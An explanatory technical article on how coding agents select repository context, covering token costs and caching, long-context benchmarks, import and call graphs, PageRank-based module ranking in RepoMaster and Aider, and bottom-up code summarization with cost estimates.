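# Building context for coding agents in large repositories: module summaries, key classes and chunked retrieval

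## Why a repository must be reduced before an agent can use it

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to work on software. The model reads, searches and edits files and runs commands, repeating these steps until it has finished the task. The files are in a repository, which holds everything belonging to one software project, including the record of past changes. Many repositories contain far more text than a model can take in at once, and even when all the text fits, including it has drawbacks. Some procedure therefore has to select the text the model sees, which practitioners call context engineering.

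### The agent loop and its bill

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user reports that an online shop's checkout ignores discounts. The agent program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on the working folder and the user's report, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request to run a tool, such as a search for "discount". The program runs the search, appends the output to the prompt and sends it all back. In successive replies, the model may then request to open a file, edit it and run the tests, and a failing test starts another round. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

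Models process text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. *STRATUM* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) reports an average of 4.17 bytes per token across six open-source projects. At that rate, a 100-kilobyte source file comes to about 24,000 tokens. A model's context is the text it receives for one response. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, including its reply.

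Codex sends the entire conversation again with every call, partly so that OpenAI's servers need not store it. That makes the arithmetic unpleasant. If the first prompt holds *S* tokens, each call adds *a* more, and the agent makes *n* calls, it sends

*nS* + *a* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens in all. Take a first prompt of 20,000 tokens and 50 calls that each add 2,000 tokens of search results and code. The total is 1,000,000 + 2,450,000 = 3.45 million tokens, although no single prompt exceeds 118,000. At $10 per million input tokens, the price in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, this run costs $34.50 before the model's own output.

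Prompt caching removes much of this cost. When a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, the server reuses the earlier computation and the provider charges less. *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI* (2026) reports savings of up to 90% of input cost. In that best case, the run above costs about $4.50, because each token costs full price the first time and a tenth of that on every later call. But the match must be continuous from the first token, so a change near the top of the prompt loses the discount on everything after it. An agent's starting context, which is what it learns about the repository before its first step, is also the text that is billed most often.

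### How large repositories are

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023), the best-known test of coding agents, contains 2,294 tasks drawn from bug reports and feature requests in 12 popular Python projects. The average task comes with a repository of 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests. At roughly ten tokens per line, that is over four million tokens. The accepted human fix edits an average of 32.8 lines in 1.7 files.

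Sehgal and colleagues counted tokens directly, including documentation and configuration files:

| Repository | What it is | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Django | web framework | 6.2 million |
| scikit-learn | machine-learning library | 4.8 million |
| Redis | in-memory database | 4.7 million |
| Vue core | framework for web interfaces | 1.5 million |
| Flask | small web framework | 0.27 million |
| requests | library for web requests | 0.15 million |

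The largest windows in production hold about a million tokens, so Django is six times too big. Flask and requests would fit, so selecting only part of the code in projects of their size needs another justification. Sehgal and colleagues put the whole repository into one prompt, described the symptom of a real bug, and asked Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to name the faulty file. It succeeded in 14 of 16 trials, compared with 6 of 24 when it used keyword search instead. The single large prompt took a median of 164,400 tokens, slightly fewer than the 196,600 that a typical search session used in total.

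Sending everything is a reasonable plan for one question about a small project. But an agent that edits and tests over 50 calls would send those 164,400 tokens 50 times, or about 8.2 million tokens, not counting the tokens its own work adds.

### Why a larger window does not settle the matter

Context windows have grown a thousandfold in a few years and may well become large enough to hold Django, but long contexts would still be expensive and slow. Providers usually quote one price per token regardless of length, even though a token costs more to produce at the end of a long context than at the start of a short one. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *You don't need long context*, using rented graphics processors and three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Serving a window of 256,000 tokens instead of 16,000 made each generated token 3.6 times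 as expensive for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next. On a small local machine, the time between tokens roughly doubled for several models as the input lengthened.

The newest models have largely stopped overlooking facts buried in a long text, which was the oldest complaint about long inputs, so it is harder than it was a year ago to say whether long inputs also make models work worse. On a recall test with eight hidden items, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to a million. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% in the longer range. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these releases closely, thought OpenAI might have solved one of the persistent problems with long inputs.

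Programming requires more than recall, though. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recall, which is finding a stated fact, from state tracking, which is working out an answer by applying a series of changes. One task gives a model some files from a real repository and a long sequence of commits (recorded changes), then asks for three to five lines as they stand after the last commit. At 512,000 tokens, the frontier models in the study, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were nearly perfect on recall. Their state-tracking scores varied widely, and none reached the maximum. Some of the models tested at several context lengths lost up to 80% of their score on the harder tasks as the context grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

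That result has two limitations. Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve the tracking tasks by writing code, whereas an agent can reopen the file and see its current state. They also did not test GPT-6 Astra. The finding is most relevant to material that accumulates during a session, such as a file that the model read twenty steps ago and has since edited three times.

Other measurements support the same conclusion less strongly. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Extending the range from 128,000 tokens to a million cut the overall score by 24.3% on average, with Claude Opus 4.6 losing 8.5% and one configuration of GLM-4.7 losing 60.5%. Part of the average drop comes from models with context windows that were too short, since the test cut the middle out of any input that did not fit. Scores for understanding code also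 fell less than scores for retrieval and question answering. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning over graphs amid unrelated text, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% at 200,000 tokens to 60% at 922,000, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38% and 44% throughout, so that model struggled more with the task than with the length.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines a model's effective context length as the largest context at which it still meets a chosen standard of reliability on a particular kind of work. A model can therefore have a long effective context length for looking up a fact and a much shorter one for a change that depends on how several files fit together. The same work cites LongCodeU, a 2025 benchmark on which nine models deteriorated markedly beyond 32,000 tokens and did worst on relationships between pieces of code. Those models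 are now old, but the weakness still matters because relationships between files are most of what makes a large repository hard.

The most direct evidence on coding comes from Belcak and colleagues, who had agents fix issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks checked by people. In one condition, the agents kept their whole conversation. In the others, they had to replace it with a short summary whenever it reached a threshold, which is called compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 84.4% of the tasks with its full history and 88.8% with a cap of 48,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 70.0% to 74.8% with a cap of 24,000. These are the results for the best of four caps for each model, so the comparison favors short contexts. With its full history, the median Sol run also peaked at only 18,000 tokens, well below the point where compaction would begin. The cap therefore changed nothing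 for at least half the tasks, and some of the gain is probably luck. The experiment does support the conclusion that agents lost little by working in a small context, provided they could go back to the files.

Size and cost are therefore the solid reasons for reducing a repository. Confusion is also a reason, but it depends on the model and the task, and it is declining fastest on tasks that require only recall.

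### Three structures that a program can extract

To choose parts of a repository sensibly, a program needs to know what the parts are and how they connect. It can get much of this without running the code and without a language model. Take a small shop project whose file `prices.py` contains this function:

```python
def total(items):
    return sum(item.price for item in items)
```

A parser turns these lines into a syntax tree, a nested description of the code by grammatical role. The top node is a function definition with the name `total` and one parameter, `items`. It contains a return statement, which contains a call to `sum`, and so on down to single names. A program can use the tree to list every class and function in a file, with line numbers and documentation, or to strip out the bodies and keep only names and signatures (a skeleton). It can also split a file between functions instead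 of in the middle of one.

The import graph connects files. Each module, meaning each source file, is a point, and an arrow runs from a module to every module it imports. The file `cart.py` begins:

```python
# shop/cart.py
from shop.prices import total
```

This gives an arrow from `cart.py` to `prices.py`. If forty modules have arrows into `prices.py`, a change to it could affect all forty, so a newcomer to the project should probably know about it.

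The call graph works one level down, with functions as its points. Further on in `cart.py` stands:

```python
def checkout(cart):
    return total(cart.items)
```

Here the arrow runs from `checkout` to `total`. An agent investigating the missing discount could follow it directly from the function the user complained about to the one that adds up the prices. Call graphs are harder to get right than import graphs because in Python, which function to call can be decided while the program runs, and then the source code alone doesn't show where the arrow should go. *RepoMaster* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) derives both graphs from the syntax trees of a project's Python files and weights each arrow, for example by how often one function calls another.

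Sehgal and colleagues checked how much of the useful structure an import graph captures, using 752 recent bug fixes in Django, Flask and scikit-learn. The median fix edited two files. In Django, those files plus everything they import or that imports them came to 32 files and 114,532 tokens, or 2.7% of the Python code. That would fit easily in current context windows, but the agent must first find the files to edit.

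They then took 3,695 pairs of files that developers had changed in the same commit, adding a fourth project, requests. A direct import links 23.5% of these pairs, compared with 0.9% of random pairs, so the graph does help identify files that change together. Yet 47.3% of the pairs had no connection even when they followed chains of imports of any length and matched test files to source files by name. Some of these connections may be missing because they built the graph from the latest version of each project, while the commits were older. The rest of the gap comes from links that no import statement records, such as two files that follow the same convention or repeat the same logic. Version history can reveal some of these links, which is one reason to use it alongside the graphs.

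### Finding, editing and using code

People speak of giving an agent context as if it were one service. It covers at least three jobs, and each needs different text.

To find the code it needs to change, an agent might have to pick two files out of three thousand. Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, observe that agents spend much of their effort on this search. Timing also seems to matter. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) cites a study by Mehtiyev and Assunção of 9,374 agent runs, in which successful agents gathered context before they began to edit. A sentence about each file may be enough for an agent to find the right ones.

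To edit code, a model needs its exact text, because it has to reproduce the lines it replaces. *Skip the Compressor* (Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Python tool called twine. A user reported that some error messages were missing the letter *f* that goes before the opening quotation mark and tells Python to fill in the variables. One method ranked passages by their similarity to the report. It filled the available space with the project's bug-report templates and left out the file that contained the bug. Another method deleted tokens that looked dispensable. It kept the right file but dropped some of the *f*s and quotation marks, so the model wrote a patch for a line that did not exist.

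Using the repository as a tool is another kind of task. Wang and colleagues designed RepoMaster for jobs such as restoring a damaged photograph with software that someone else has published. The agent has to learn which script to start, what arguments it takes and which classes to import. It may change a setting or repair a broken path, but it has no reported bug to find. Seeing a file that is central to the project's design helps this agent, though the same file may be irrelevant to an agent fixing a bug in a remote part of the project.

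A module summary can therefore be excellent for finding code but useless for editing it, because a paraphrase doesn't contain the exact lines. Similarly, a method's success in tasks that use repositories is weak evidence that it will help to repair them.

The three methods differ in what they keep. The first writes a short summary of each module that ranks as important, which gives the agent an overview in little space but omits the code. The second shows the source code of a few key classes, which preserves exact names and behaviour but takes up far more room per file. The third cuts documents into chunks and retrieves those that seem relevant to the task, which helps only if the ranking finds the right passage. RepoMaster combines all three. It scores modules and classes by their place in the project, puts the summaries and key classes into the starting context, and retrieves chunks later,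 when the agent opens a document too long to show whole.

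## Ranking the modules by importance

Module summaries and key classes both depend on a ranking. RepoMaster, for instance, puts summaries of only 20 modules into the starting context, while an average SWE-bench repository has about 3,000 files. A program has to choose the 20, and it may have to do so before the task is given. Such programs usually compute an importance score for every module from the repository's structure and history. RepoMaster and an older coding assistant called Aider both do this with methods based on PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages.

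### PageRank on an import graph

The simplest measure of a module's importance is the number of other modules that import it. But this treats all imports alike, so an import from an abandoned script counts as much as one from the core of the program. PageRank gives an import more weight when the importing module is important. *PageRank*, a page in the manual for the Neo4j graph database, gives the underlying assumption for the web, roughly that a page is only as important as the pages that link to it.

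A program can compute a module's importance as its PageRank, the share of the time that an imaginary reader would spend there over a very long random walk through the imports. The reader opens a random module, follows one of its imports at random, and continues from there. Before each step, there is a 15% chance that the reader restarts, which means opening a random module instead of following an import. The reader also restarts after reaching a module with no imports.

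For a project with *N* modules, the PageRank of module *m* is

PR(*m*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* · [ Σ PR(*k*)/*C*(*k*) + *E*/*N* ]

The sum runs over every module *k* that imports *m*, and *C*(*k*) is the number of modules that *k* imports. *E* is the combined PageRank of the modules that import nothing, which the formula divides equally among all the modules. The damping factor *d* is the probability of following an import, usually 0.85. The program first gives every module a PageRank of 1/*N*, then applies the formula repeatedly until the values barely change.

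A small command-line tool might have five modules. The entry point, `cli.py`, reads the user's command and imports `engine.py` and `config.py`. The engine carries out the command and imports `models.py` and `utils.py`, and `models.py` also imports `utils.py`. `config.py` and `utils.py` import nothing.

| Module | Start | After one round | After two rounds | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `utils` | 0.200 | 0.353 | 0.354 | 0.353 |
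| `models` | 0.200 | 0.183 | 0.199 | 0.191 |
| `engine` | 0.200 | 0.183 | 0.163 | 0.169 |
| `config` | 0.200 | 0.183 | 0.163 | 0.169 |
| `cli` | 0.200 | 0.098 | 0.121 | 0.119 |

The helper file has the highest score from the first round on because it receives half the score `engine` passes on and all of the score `models` passes on. Nothing imports `cli`, so its score comes only from restarts.

This is a reasonable ranking of what the rest of the code relies on. A bad change to `utils.py` could break every other module except `config.py`. But someone who wants to run the tool needs `cli.py` first, and PageRank puts it last. Reversing the arrows, so that rank flows from the imported module to the importer, almost inverts the order, giving 0.40 for `cli`, 0.26 for `engine`, 0.14 for `models` and 0.10 each for `config` and `utils`. RepoMaster is meant to get other people's software running,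 so it is a little surprising that its PageRank uses the direction that ranks helper modules highest.

Ranking code this way predates coding agents. *Using Network Analysis for Recommendation of Central Software Classes* (2012) describes earlier work by Perin and colleagues, who ran PageRank over the classes of Pharo, a Smalltalk programming system, and compared the result with the classes that an introductory book mentions. That is a sensible check of whether a ranking would help a newcomer, but it doesn't test whether the ranking would help someone fix a particular bug.

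### RepoMaster's six features

PageRank supplies one of the six features in the module score that Wang and colleagues designed for RepoMaster. The score is

*I*(*m*) = min(dependency + complexity + usage + semantic + documentation + Git, 10)

Every feature has a weight of 1, and the total is capped at 10. An appendix gives full algorithms for the dependency and complexity features, but it describes the other four in words and leaves out most of the numbers.

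The dependency feature is 10 times the module's PageRank, computed with an unusual restart rule. When RepoMaster scores a module, a restart is twice as likely to land on that module as on any other, so RepoMaster has to run PageRank once per module. The table below applies the published algorithm to the five modules. The calculation assumes that a reader who reaches a dead end restarts with the same probabilities, which is the default in NetworkX, a widely used Python graph library.

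| Module | Points with uniform restarts | Points under RepoMaster's rule |
|---|---|---|
| `utils` | 3.53 | 4.21 |
| `config` | 1.69 | 2.57 |
| `models` | 1.91 | 2.54 |
| `engine` | 1.69 | 2.28 |
| `cli` | 1.19 | 1.85 |

Every module scores higher, and the first and last places stay the same. But `config` moves up to second for a reason that has little to do with its importance. A reader who lands there has nothing to follow, so they restart immediately, with a double chance of returning to `config`. A reader at `engine` usually goes on to `models` or `utils` before restarting. Wang and colleagues say only that the rule emphasizes the module being scored, and it is hard to see how this improves the ranking.

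The complexity feature is cruder. It is meant to approximate cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent routes through a piece of code. The algorithm counts how often the words `if`, `for`, `while` and `except` occur in the file, divides by 50 and caps the result at 1. It then finds the most deeply indented function definition, counting four spaces as one level, and adds 0.3 × level/5, up to 0.3. A file with 30 of those words and a function two levels deep scores 0.6 + 0.12 = 0.72, and the maximum score is 1.3. Taken literally, this method counts a `for` in a comment the same as a loop. It also favors long files.

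The usage feature counts how often other modules import this one and how often code calls its functions and classes. It overlaps with the dependency feature, because a helper that everything imports earns points under both. Wang and colleagues nonetheless describe the six features as orthogonal, meaning that each measures something separate.

The semantic feature gives points for names, using two lists. The first contains file names that conventionally mark an important file: `__init__`, `app`, `settings`, `config`, `utils` and `constants`. The second contains words that may appear in the name of a module or function, such as `main`, `core`, `engine`, `api`, `service` and `scheduler`. This only partly corrects the low rank PageRank gives the entry point. The word `cli` is on neither list, so `cli.py` benefits only if it contains a function called `main`, as many entry points do. The engine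 earns points for its name, but so does `utils.py`, which was already in first place. The first list also gives points to `__init__.py`, the file that marks a folder as a Python package, which is often empty.

The documentation score starts with the length of the module's docstring, the description a programmer can write at the top of a Python file. It rises if the docstring also describes parameters and return values or gives examples. The score probably reflects the programmer's habits more than the module's role. A good docstring makes a module easier to summarize accurately, but that is a different reason for choosing it than importance.

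The Git feature combines the number of commits that touched a file with the date of the latest one, with recency making up 30% of the result. Of the six features, it most directly reflects where developers have been working, so it may also best predict where they will work next. But it breaks easily. RepoMaster gives a score of zero to files outside a Git repository, including every file in a project downloaded as a zip archive. In a shallow clone, which fetches only the latest commit, every file appears to have the same commit count and date.

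This description omits the scales of four features, so it is not enough on its own to reproduce *I*(*m*). The missing constants would have to come from RepoMaster's code, which Wang and colleagues have published.

### Equal weights and unequal ranges

A weight of 1 on every feature is neutral only if the features have similar ranges, and dependency and complexity do not. With uniform restarts, the PageRanks in a project add up to 1, so the average dependency score in a project of *N* modules is 10/*N*, which is 2 points for five modules and 0.05 points for 200. RepoMaster's restart rule raises these averages to 2.7 points for five modules and to between 0.06 and 0.1 points for 200, depending on how the 200 modules import one another. Complexity can reach 1.3 points in a project of any size.

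This can reverse a ranking. Suppose `utils.py` contains 20 branching words and no indented functions, and so scores 0.4 for complexity. The engine has 60 branching words and ordinary class methods, one level deep, and scores 1.06. On these two features, `utils.py` ranks above the engine in the five-module project, by 4.61 to 3.34.

If the same two files were in a project of 200 modules, where `utils` had ten times the average PageRank and `engine` had the average, `utils` would get about 0.5 points for dependency and 0.9 in total, while `engine` would get about 1.1 in total. `engine` would now rank higher, even though `utils` would be much more central, relative to the average module, than it was in the small project.

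At 3,010 files, the average dependency score is below 0.01 points, while a single extra `if` is worth 0.02. PageRank therefore does little more than break ties, except for a few modules that much of the project imports. The effect of the other four features depends on their unpublished scales. If each reaches a maximum of about one point, as complexity roughly does, the ranking of a large project would depend mainly on branching words, names, docstrings and commits. Such a ranking may still be reasonable, but it would reflect the project's structure much less than the formula suggests.

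A simple fix is to divide each module's PageRank by the largest in the project, which would give the top module 1 point whatever the project's size. RepoMaster already does something similar when it scores classes, dividing each count by the repository's maximum. With comparable ranges, the weights would reflect how much each part of the score matters relative to the others, and someone could fit them to records of which files developers changed.

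It is unclear whether any of this affects results. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Wang and colleagues removed parts of RepoMaster and ran the rest with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They tested it on GitTaskBench, which has 54 practical tasks that each call for one of 18 existing repositories. The full system passed 22 tasks. Without the structural analysis, which includes the ranking, it passed 21, and its token use rose from 250,000 to 274,000 per task. A difference of one task out of 54 could easily be luck. The experiment removed the graphs and the ranking together, so it doesn't test the six features or their weights.

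### How Aider ranks symbols

Aider, an open-source coding assistant that runs in a terminal, ranks individual symbols (the names of functions, classes and similar definitions) as well as files, and takes the conversation into account. Aider's *Building a better repository map with tree sitter* (2023) explains the idea. The details of the calculation come from two descriptions of Aider's source code. OpenOxide's *Repo Mapping* quotes the ranking code and compares it with other tools. The specification for repo-mapper, a reimplementation in Rust, sets out Aider's behavior rule by rule.

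Aider first extracts the symbols. It uses tree-sitter, a parsing library that covers many programming languages, to find every definition and every use of a name in the code.

Aider then builds a graph of files, with an arrow from each file that uses a name to each file that defines it. It matches by name alone. Aider's map of its own code shows a method called `run` in both `base_coder.py` and `commands.py`, so a file that calls either method gets arrows to both.

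Each arrow has a weight, which starts at 1 and changes according to these rules:

| Condition | Effect on the weight |
|---|---|
| The user has mentioned the name | × 10 |
| The name has at least eight characters and a compound form, such as `apply_discount` or `applyDiscount` | × 10 |
| The name begins with an underscore, Python's sign for private code | × 0.1 |
| More than five files define the name | × 0.1 |
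| The file uses the name *r* times | × √*r* |

The rules for compound names and for names with many definitions are meant to separate informative names from common words like `data` and `index`. Taking the square root of the number of calls keeps a function with hundreds of calls from dominating the ranking.

Suppose `cart.py` in the online shop uses `apply_discount` once, `shipping_cost` four times and `log` once, and that a different file defines each name. The three arrows start with weights of 10, 20 and 1, so `apply_discount` receives 32% of the rank that `cart.py` passes on and `shipping_cost` receives 65%. If the user then mentions `apply_discount`, its weight rises to 100 and its share to 83%, while the share of `shipping_cost` falls to 17%.

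The next step is PageRank with biased restarts. Each restart goes to a file that the user has added to the conversation or mentioned, or whose path contains a name the user mentioned. If there are no such files, restarts can go to any file in the repository.

Finally, Aider ranks the symbols. It divides each file's PageRank among the file's outgoing arrows in proportion to their weights, then adds up the shares each symbol receives. If `cart.py` has a PageRank of 0.3, the definition of `apply_discount` gets 83% of that, or about 0.25, plus any shares from other files. The map shows the highest-ranking definitions as a skeleton, grouped by file. It leaves out files already in the conversation, since the model has their full text.

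Another rule multiplies the weight of every arrow leaving a conversation file by 50. This appears to have almost no effect, although OpenOxide calls it the most influential rule of all. PageRank and the final step both divide a file's rank among its arrows in proportion to their weights, so multiplying all the weights by the same factor changes nothing. The 50 matters only relative to the arrows that Aider adds from a file to itself for each definition that nothing uses, because these keep a fixed weight of 0.1. The biased restarts and the bonus for mentioned names tie the map to the conversation.

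Aider's repository map takes up about 1,000 tokens by default. It can grow to eight times that when the conversation contains no files, since the model then has no other view of the code. Aider places some conventional files, such as `README.md` and `pyproject.toml`, ahead of everything else because they matter to a reader but a graph of code would rank them low or leave them out. It switches the map off for some models because, according to Aider, the map easily overwhelms and confuses weaker ones.

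Other agents mostly lack a ranked map, so they usually have to search for what they need as they work. OpenOxide found no ranking of symbols in Codex, which gives the user a file finder and loads instructions that developers have written in `AGENTS.md` files. OpenCode, another open-source agent, sends questions about symbols to language servers, the programs behind features like "go to definition" in code editors. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, examined the source code of eleven agents, including Aider, Codex and OpenCode. None of them retrieves code with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They rely on text search, parsing, file-name patterns and Markdown files with instructions.

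### Fixed and task-dependent importance

RepoMaster's module score is a fixed ranking, which stays the same whatever the user wants. Aider's is task-dependent. The difference is easy to see in the five-module tool, where changing the restarts is enough to reorder the modules. The table shows plain PageRank, without Aider's weights:

| Module | Restarts anywhere | Restarts only at `cli` | Restarts only at `models` |
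|---|---|---|---|
| `cli` | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0 |
| `engine` | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0 |
| `config` | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0 |
| `models` | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| `utils` | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.46 |

When the user is working on `cli.py`, the two modules it imports directly move ahead of the general helper, which seems right. The last column is less satisfactory because `engine` scores zero, although a programmer who changes `models.py` needs to know that `engine.py` depends on it. The score is zero because the arrows run only from the code that uses something to the code it uses, as they do in Aider. In a real project, loops in the graph would leave fewer files at exactly zero, but the map would still be good at showing what new code can call and poor at showing what an edit might break.

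A neighborhood search avoids that problem. *RepoGraph* (Ouyang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) builds a graph whose nodes are single lines of code that define or use a function or class. It links definitions to the lines that refer to them, and leaves out calls to Python's built-in functions and outside libraries, which would add links irrelevant to the project. The search starts from a term related to the task and collects everything within a set number of links.

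For a bug report about `separability_matrix`, a function in the astronomy library astropy, the agent starts its search from that name. In the paper's illustration, it identifies the class `Model` from the result and searches again from there. The search doesn't consider importance to the project as a whole, so a function that half the repository uses appears only if it is nearby.

When Ouyang and colleagues added RepoGraph to four existing systems, success rates on SWE-bench rose by an average of 32.8% in relative terms. This supports giving an agent the code connected to its task, but it doesn't show that doing so works better than a fixed ranking. They tested each system with and without the graph, but never with a list of central modules. The systems are also about two years old, and today's agents search much better unaided.

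Some tools let the user choose whether to focus the map. repo-mapper has one command for a general map and another that focuses on a named function or file. The focused version gives the named file ten times the restart weight that a file in the conversation would get, and moves it to the front of the map. If several files define a function with the given name, they share the weight equally and the tool prints a warning.

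The argument against a fixed ranking is that central code is often irrelevant to the task. Suppose every module in the online shop imports `settings.py`, which holds the currency and the database address. PageRank would put it at or near the top. The user reports that checkout ignores discounts, and the faulty line is in `promotions.py`, which only `cart.py` imports. Knowing about `settings.py` would help a new employee, but it wouldn't help the agent fix this bug.

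This is probably common in large repositories. If bugs were spread evenly across a repository of 3,000 files, a list of 20 modules would contain a given faulty file less than 1% of the time. Bugs aren't spread evenly, and central files that change often probably have more than their share, but the list would have to be many times more likely to contain the faulty file before anyone could rely on it to find bugs.

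One weakness of a task-dependent ranking is that it needs a good starting point. Bug reports often describe a symptom without naming any code. If the user writes only that some customers pay too much, a program may find no matching name, or it may match "customers" to the wrong file and build the map around that file. Ouyang and colleagues also argue that agents without an overall view of the repository focus too narrowly on particular files.

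The fixed ranking is also cheaper. A program can compute it once for each version of the repository, and the resulting text stays the same from one task to the next, so it keeps the discount for cached prompts. A map that changes with the conversation loses that discount.

A fixed ranking is therefore a reasonable default for an agent using an unfamiliar repository, preferably adjusted to move entry points nearer the top. For an agent repairing one, a ranking that starts from the code named in the bug report and follows links in both directions is better. If the report names no code, the agent will probably have to search before either ranking can help much.

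## Writing module summaries and keeping them current

Once the files are ranked, a language model has to describe them. RepoMaster, by Wang and colleagues, gives its agent about one line on each of the 20 highest-ranked modules. For `cart.py` in the online shop, a useful line might be "Holds the customer's basket; `checkout` adds up the prices, and offers come from `promotions.py`." That would help an agent trying to find out why a discount is missing, while "Handles cart functionality" would be accurate but no help.

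The simplest way to get a one-line summary of a file is to show a model the whole file and ask for one. This works less well for a very long file or a folder of many files, so several systems summarize small pieces first and then combine the results.

### Building summaries from the bottom up

*Hierarchical Repository-Level Code Summarization for Business Applications Using Local LLMs* (Dhulshette, Shah and Kulkarni, 2025) summarizes Java software that telephone companies use to manage customers and bills. A parser splits each file into functions, variables and other parts, and a model summarizes each part using a prompt for its type. The prompt for functions asks for inputs, outputs, steps, side effects and purpose. The model then summarizes each file from the summaries of its parts, without seeing the code again, and each package (a folder of related Java files) from the file summaries.

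The file prompt also describes the telephone business and what the software is for. This helps the model write that a file sets prices for residential customers by region, rather than only that it handles a web request.

*Code-Craft* (Sounthiraraj, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) instead works upward from called functions to their callers. It first summarizes the functions that call nothing else in the project, then those whose callees all have summaries, and repeats this second step until it has covered every function. If some functions call each other in a circle, it breaks the circle by summarizing one of them early. Each prompt contains a function's code and the summaries of the functions it calls. The last step combines the function summaries in each file into a module summary.

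In the shop, this order puts `total` before `checkout`. The only line in `checkout` passes the cart's items to `total`, so the model can learn little from `checkout` alone about what happens to them. With the summary of `total` in the prompt, the model can write that `checkout` returns the sum of the item prices.

### What each level loses

A function summary omits the exact code, including details that can be important. Dhulshette and colleagues tell the model to explain a variable without revealing its value, so a summary might describe a constant as the sales tax rate but not include the actual rate of 20%.

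Summaries of whole files leave out some functions and variables. When Dhulshette and colleagues gave whole files to Llama 3.2, a small open-weight model, its summaries missed about 11% of the functions and 24% of the variables. GPT-4 missed 9% of the functions and 11% of the variables. Summarizing each part separately avoids these gaps, as long as the file summary lists every part. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a literature review, reports that summarizing a whole repository in a single pass also often omits business rules and technical details. The review relies partly on Dhulshette and colleagues' study, so it is not independent confirmation.

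Package summaries lose the most detail. Dhulshette and colleagues pass up only the purpose and role of each file, so a package summary can lead an agent to the right folder but not to the right function. *Agent4cs* (Tang, Sarikayak and colleagues, 2026) adds an extra model call to limit this loss by extracting keywords from the summaries of subfolders. The next summary up draws on these keywords as well as the summaries directly below it. With some models, this raised keyword coverage by up to 38% over two simpler methods. This is a fairly weak test because the method puts those keywords into the prompt, but it does show that terms otherwise disappear from higher-level summaries.

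### Full code, skeletons or summaries as input

The detail a model preserves matters only if it improves the final description. *Commenting Higher-level Code Unit* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten popular Java projects, giving GPT-4, CodeLlama and CodeGemma three kinds of input: the full code, a skeleton without function bodies, and summaries of the parts. Five experienced developers rated the resulting descriptions from 1 to 5, for 200 files and for 17 packages of at most ten files each.

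| Input | Files | Packages | Packages where every summary was readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full code | 4.46 | 2.76 | 3.21 |
| Skeleton | 3.40 | 3.20 | 3.18 |
| Summaries of the parts | 3.33 | 3.51 | 3.51 |

For single files, full code scored much higher than the alternatives with all three models. The skeleton was the economical choice, cutting GPT-4's input by about 75% but lowering its score by 23%. Starting with a summary of each function cost more than using the skeleton and scored slightly lower on average.

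For packages, the order reversed, partly because the two smaller models failed on long prompts. CodeGemma sometimes repeated brackets or spaces, and CodeLlama wrote Python code unrelated to the Java it was given. Working from file summaries still led by about 0.3 points in the last column, which excludes the seven packages where this happened.

The package result is less certain than it looks. The developers gave GPT-4 the lowest marks, probably because it wrote one short paragraph while the others wrote several sections, but a starting context needs a short paragraph. Sun and colleagues also used GPT-4 to judge 33 larger packages, and file summaries again scored higher as input. But the judge read the same file summaries instead of the code, which favored descriptions based on them. The models are also old, and a current one might describe a ten-file package well from its code.

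The file result should hold for longer, since a larger context window gives no reason to prefer a paraphrase to the code itself. Dhulshette and colleagues found that whole-file prompts miss functions, but a one-line overview omits most functions anyway, so full code is still the better input for it. An index that must find every function needs a separate entry for each one, regardless of what the file summary contains.

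### What the model calls cost

Bottom-up summaries take many model calls. The telephone software has 762 functions, 704 variables, 122 class files and 36 packages. Summarizing each with one call would take 1,624 calls for a fairly small project.

Suppose a larger repository has 1,000 files, 100 packages, 10,000 functions and a million tokens of code. Each call includes 300 tokens of instructions, and a summary takes 60 tokens for a function, 80 for a file and 150 for a package. The costs below assume $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens, the January 2026 prices for GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model, on the hosting service Groq.

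| What the model summarizes | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top 20 files | 20 | 26,000 | 1,600 | $0.002 |
| Every file | 1,000 | 1.3 million | 80,000 | $0.12 |
| Every file and its functions, in one call per file | 1,000 | 1.3 million | 680,000 | $0.30 |
| Functions, then files, then packages | 11,100 | 5.0 million | 695,000 | $0.58 |

Two thirds of the input in the last row is the same instructions, sent 11,100 times. *Meta-RAG on Large Codebases Using Code Summarization* (Tawosi, Alamir and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this repetition by requesting the file, class and function summaries in a single response, as in the third row.

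Real bills are probably higher. Caumartin, Chen and Costa (2026), in *Retrieval-Oriented Code Representations in Agentic Bug Localization*, paid the same prices to write three summaries of every file in 500 repository snapshots, which averaged 654 files each. They spent $1.47 per snapshot, but applying the arithmetic above to their token counts gives about $0.60. Much of the difference may be the model's reasoning before its answer, which providers charge for as output.

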